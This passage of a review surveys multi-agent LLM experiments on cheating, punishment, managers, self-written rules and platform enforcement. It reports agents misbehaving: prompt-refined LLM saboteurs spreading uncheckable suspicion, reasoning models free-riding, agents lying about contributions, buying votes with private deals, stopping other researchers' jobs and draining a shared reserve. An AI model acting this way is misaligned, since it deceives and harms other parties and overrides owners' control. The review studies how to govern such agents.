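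The mediator prevented cheating instead of punishing it. If both traders handed a deal to the mediator, it carried out both sides, so neither could keep the other's goods without delivering their own. Using it was free, and agents used it for 58% of their trades. Ng and Shen then tried to break this system by using language-model agents as cheats, and they improved the cheats' instructions over six versions. The most effective version made honest partners suspicious of each other through claims that nobody could check. It cut honest agents' earnings by 13%, but they still did better than in the market without any additions, where the cheats were simple programs.

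Agents that could change partners cut ties with cheats and looked for more reliable traders. Reputation scores without the power to change partners did not help. Contracts slowed trade to 2,717 deals, compared with 12,563 in the market with only messages, and agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

The two worst systems relied on victims or bystanders to act. In one, an agent could spend 1 point to file a complaint. If the court upheld it, the cheat lost 5 points and the victim received 3. If the complaint was invalid, the agent who filed it lost another 2. In the other system, any agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen attribute the poor results to fees that discouraged complaints and to agents leaving the punishing to others.

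That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents earned a third less with the court than without it even before any cheats arrived. A court that nobody uses should leave agents about as well off as having no court. Agents may have punished honest partners, or traded less for fear of punishment.

Ng and Shen ran each market only once. In a later run with the mediator, badly instructed saboteurs replaced the simple cheats, and honest agents earned 14% more than before. Ng and Shen attribute this gain to the extra trade that the saboteurs brought, but it may also reflect variation between runs. The regulator's overall advantage over the market with messages only was 7%, which is smaller than that 14% gain and so could be chance. The losses of 30% under the court and 43% under punishment by other agents are less likely to be chance.

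### Free-riding is a different problem

Most experiments with punishment use a public goods game, in which players choose how much to put into a pot that grows and is then divided equally. A free-rider puts in nothing and still gets a share, but doesn't take anything from the other players, so these experiments provide little evidence about theft or rushing for a common pool. They do show whether agents respond to penalties, and whether they will give up some of their own payoff to punish someone else for the benefit of the group. Common protection and peer monitoring both depend on agents being willing to do this.

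*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares published results for people with those for six Qwen 2.5 models. Four players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token they contributed to a shared pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In one version, players could then spend 1 token to take 3 from another player as punishment. This option raised people's contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to 15, but lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens.

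Some of that contrast comes from how much people and models contributed without punishment. By the last round, people had almost stopped contributing, while one of the models was still contributing 15.6 tokens. But the largest model contributed only 8, so it had plenty of room to contribute more, yet it contributed slightly less when players could punish.

Three of the six models also punished players more for contributing more. In the formula, this makes ε higher than π, so heavier penalties make matters worse. Two of the three did this in the first round, before anyone had punished them, and none showed a clear tendency to punish more after being punished. The largest model did target low contributors. All six models are small and old compared with those behind current agents, and Teo's program counted any answer it could not parse as a decision not to punish.

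More capable models do not necessarily cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared older models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Ng and Shen's summary, the older models had contribution rates of 69% to 94%, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 series had rates of 27% to 63% and arrived at free-riding through explicit reasoning.

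In that experiment, agents could choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. *PAVE* (2026) reports that GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while the reasoning models kept choosing the group without it and exploited that group. A platform that penalises taking may likewise drive away the agents it most needs to restrain. This is less likely if the platform controls something they cannot get elsewhere, such as their computing credits.

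### Managers with the power to punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* adds a manager to the public goods game. The manager sees what each player contributes and can spend tokens to punish or reward them. Grok agents contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and every time with one. Qwen agents' rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group got its manager. The researchers conclude that enforcement gets defectors to contribute.

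Most of this improvement may have come from communication, because only the groups with managers could exchange messages. In a separate experiment with messages but no manager, Grok agents contributed 95% of the time and Qwen agents 62%, nearly as often as with a manager.

A fairer comparison uses groups that each mixed five different models and could exchange messages whether or not they had an elected manager. With a manager, all six mixes cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixes that included Qwen and hardly changed in the mix without it. A manager therefore seems to help when a group contains agents that others cannot persuade. Any contribution counted as cooperation, so agents could cooperate 100% of the time while contributing little.

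Grok and Claude also lied less when everyone could see the punishments. In that condition, 0% of their messages misstated what they would contribute, compared with 4.3% for Grok and 2% for Claude when a punished agent learned neither who had punished it nor why. Qwen's share was about 21% in both conditions.

Elections were a weak check on managers. Single-model groups never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Once the job came with a salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents began offering private deals for votes. The researchers ran each setup only five times and did not report how much the results varied, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

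### Rules and rulers that agents choose

Agents that can write rules and vote on them might set up enforcement themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) gave this power to groups of six agents built on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Comparison groups had either no rules or rules found by a computer search that tested many candidates. The researchers ran each version ten times in three settings, and removed the worst-performing agent at regular intervals in every run.

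In one setting, agents collected wood, stone and gems on a small grid and could attack or rob each other. Runs without rules averaged 2.7 attacks or thefts, and runs with rules the agents wrote themselves averaged 1.6. None occurred in the ten runs with the rules from the search. Individual runs without rules ranged from no incidents to nine, so the difference between 2.7 and 1.6 may be due to chance.

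The rule that ended the stealing had no penalty. It told agents not to attack or steal unless another agent had attacked them in the same turn, and they all complied. This is better evidence that these agents obey clear instructions than it is of deterrence, the term Niranjani and colleagues use. A company can use such a rule on its own agents, but it would be much less useful on an open platform, where other people write the agents' instructions.

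The second setting was a public goods game in which players could punish each other. The search produced rules telling agents to contribute everything and to spend a token punishing anyone who did not. Groups with these rules did much better than the others. But the paper's detailed results show no spending on punishment in any run, so the agents apparently just contributed as told. The threat of punishment may have helped, but the experiment does not show that it did.

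None of the 30 self-governing groups across the three settings adopted a rule under which agents would give up some of their own resources to punish one another. But 29 of the 30 adopted some kind of administrative penalty, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little. The simulation did not carry out these penalties.

A rule that agents reliably follow can also do harm if circumstances change. When the researchers changed the public goods game so that every contribution destroyed value, the groups with rules found by search kept contributing and did worse than groups without any rules. The self-governing groups, which could see the new terms, did best.

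In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery, write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The software carries out the laws that pass. A law can penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. Agents readily drafted laws that removed members but almost never passed them. These votes do not show that the agents tolerated a member who took too much, because some of the fisheries could not support all five agents, and removing one could then save the rest.

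Agents may find it easier to choose a leader than to agree on penalties. *PAVE* describes another fishery experiment, in which GPT-4 agents voted on policies and elected a leader. Groups with leaders were better off and lasted longer than groups without them.

The largest reported fall in robbery comes from an early experiment, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Nine agents farmed, traded and robbed one another for food and land. Across 85 runs, robbery made up 39% of all actions before the agents had a single ruler and about 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74%.

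The simulation's design explains much of the result. The prompts told agents to be self-interested and to want peace and stability because they wanted to survive. An agent that gave in to a robber permanently became its subordinate, could no longer refuse its demands, and brought along its own subordinates, so one agent was likely to end up above all the others. The study also compares earlier and later periods of the same runs, so robbery might have declined partly because agents had learned who would win a fight.

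The outcome also depended on the settings. Agents that remembered only one day took more than 90 days on average to settle under a ruler, compared with 21 days in an ordinary run. When the researchers restricted GPT-3.5 to its most likely responses, the agents only robbed and resisted.

### What enforcement needs on a real platform

In these simulations, the software could identify which agent had taken each action, and agents it removed could not return. Real platforms have to create both conditions before they can punish anyone.

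A banned agent can return under a new name unless each agent's identity is tied to a verified owner, as in the marketplace that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) add in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that developers can very easily alter an agent slightly, which makes it unclear when it counts as a different agent. Attaching an agent's record to its owner avoids that question if the platform can stop owners from registering under several names. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure still missing.

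Access permissions could have prevented the takeovers in the overnight token-budget experiment, where agents' tools let them stop other researchers' jobs. A platform could require the owner's consent, as long as it has a current record of who owns each job and a way to handle owners that do not respond. A strict ban on takeovers could lower output, since runs with takeovers usually scored higher than runs without them. Permissions do not protect a common pool that every agent is entitled to use.

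A platform can set quotas for common pools. In the shared electricity reserve that agents drained when power was scarce, a limit of 2.3 kilowatt-hours per household per round would have kept total use within the amount the reserve could regrow. The platform needs a sound estimate of that amount and has to lower the quota if the pool shrinks. The quota must also apply to each responsible owner rather than each account, because otherwise agents could take more by opening more accounts.

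Usage records let a platform or other agents check an accusation. In Ng and Shen's market, agents could see a public record of trades, and crude lies about honest traders did little damage because the record contradicted them. The most harmful messages cited real trades and added claims about the traders' motives. A platform should therefore base penalties on recorded actions and give little weight to agents' claims about each other's intentions. The records must also cover refused and cancelled requests, since an agent that stops a rival's job may leave no other trace.

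With identities and records in place, a platform can match the penalty to the offence. For collusion, Idowu and colleagues propose lowering an agent's score, withdrawing some of its tools, or excluding it in stages. The agent would first lose access to valuable transactions, then be suspended for a time, and be banned permanently only for repeated or severe offences. The same penalties could apply to taking, and they resemble Castellón's small fines backed by the power to impose larger ones. The nearest test of such a scheme is the regulator in Ng and Shen's market, which had modest results in a single run.

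Penalties reach different kinds of agents in different ways. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation of agents that learned to set prices by trial and error. In it, a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average almost eliminated collusion. Each penalty directly reduced the reward those agents were learning from. A deployed language-model agent usually knows about a penalty only if its prompt or records include it, and after a suspension it may start its next task with no memory of the previous one. A platform should therefore state the penalty where the agent will read it, and make sure the owner has a reason to change the agent's instructions.

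Because mistakes happen, agents need some way to appeal. The experiments suggest keeping complaints cheap, checking them against records before acting, and reducing the influence of agents that repeatedly make false ones. Charging victims a fee and fining them for failed complaints did badly in Ng and Shen's market, and removing every agent that made a false report sometimes did worse than removing agents at random. None of these simulations let the accused appeal, although that is the most direct way to correct a wrongful penalty and so lower ε.

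Who can monitor and sanction agents depends on who governs them. A company that runs every agent can issue identities, limit tools and read all the logs by itself. When several organisations share a platform, they have to agree on the rules and on who applies them, because none of them can suspend another's agents alone. On the open internet, Reid and colleagues find that no single organisation can apply most of the available controls. A service there can still control access and limit use of its own resources, but an agent it bans can keep operating elsewhere.
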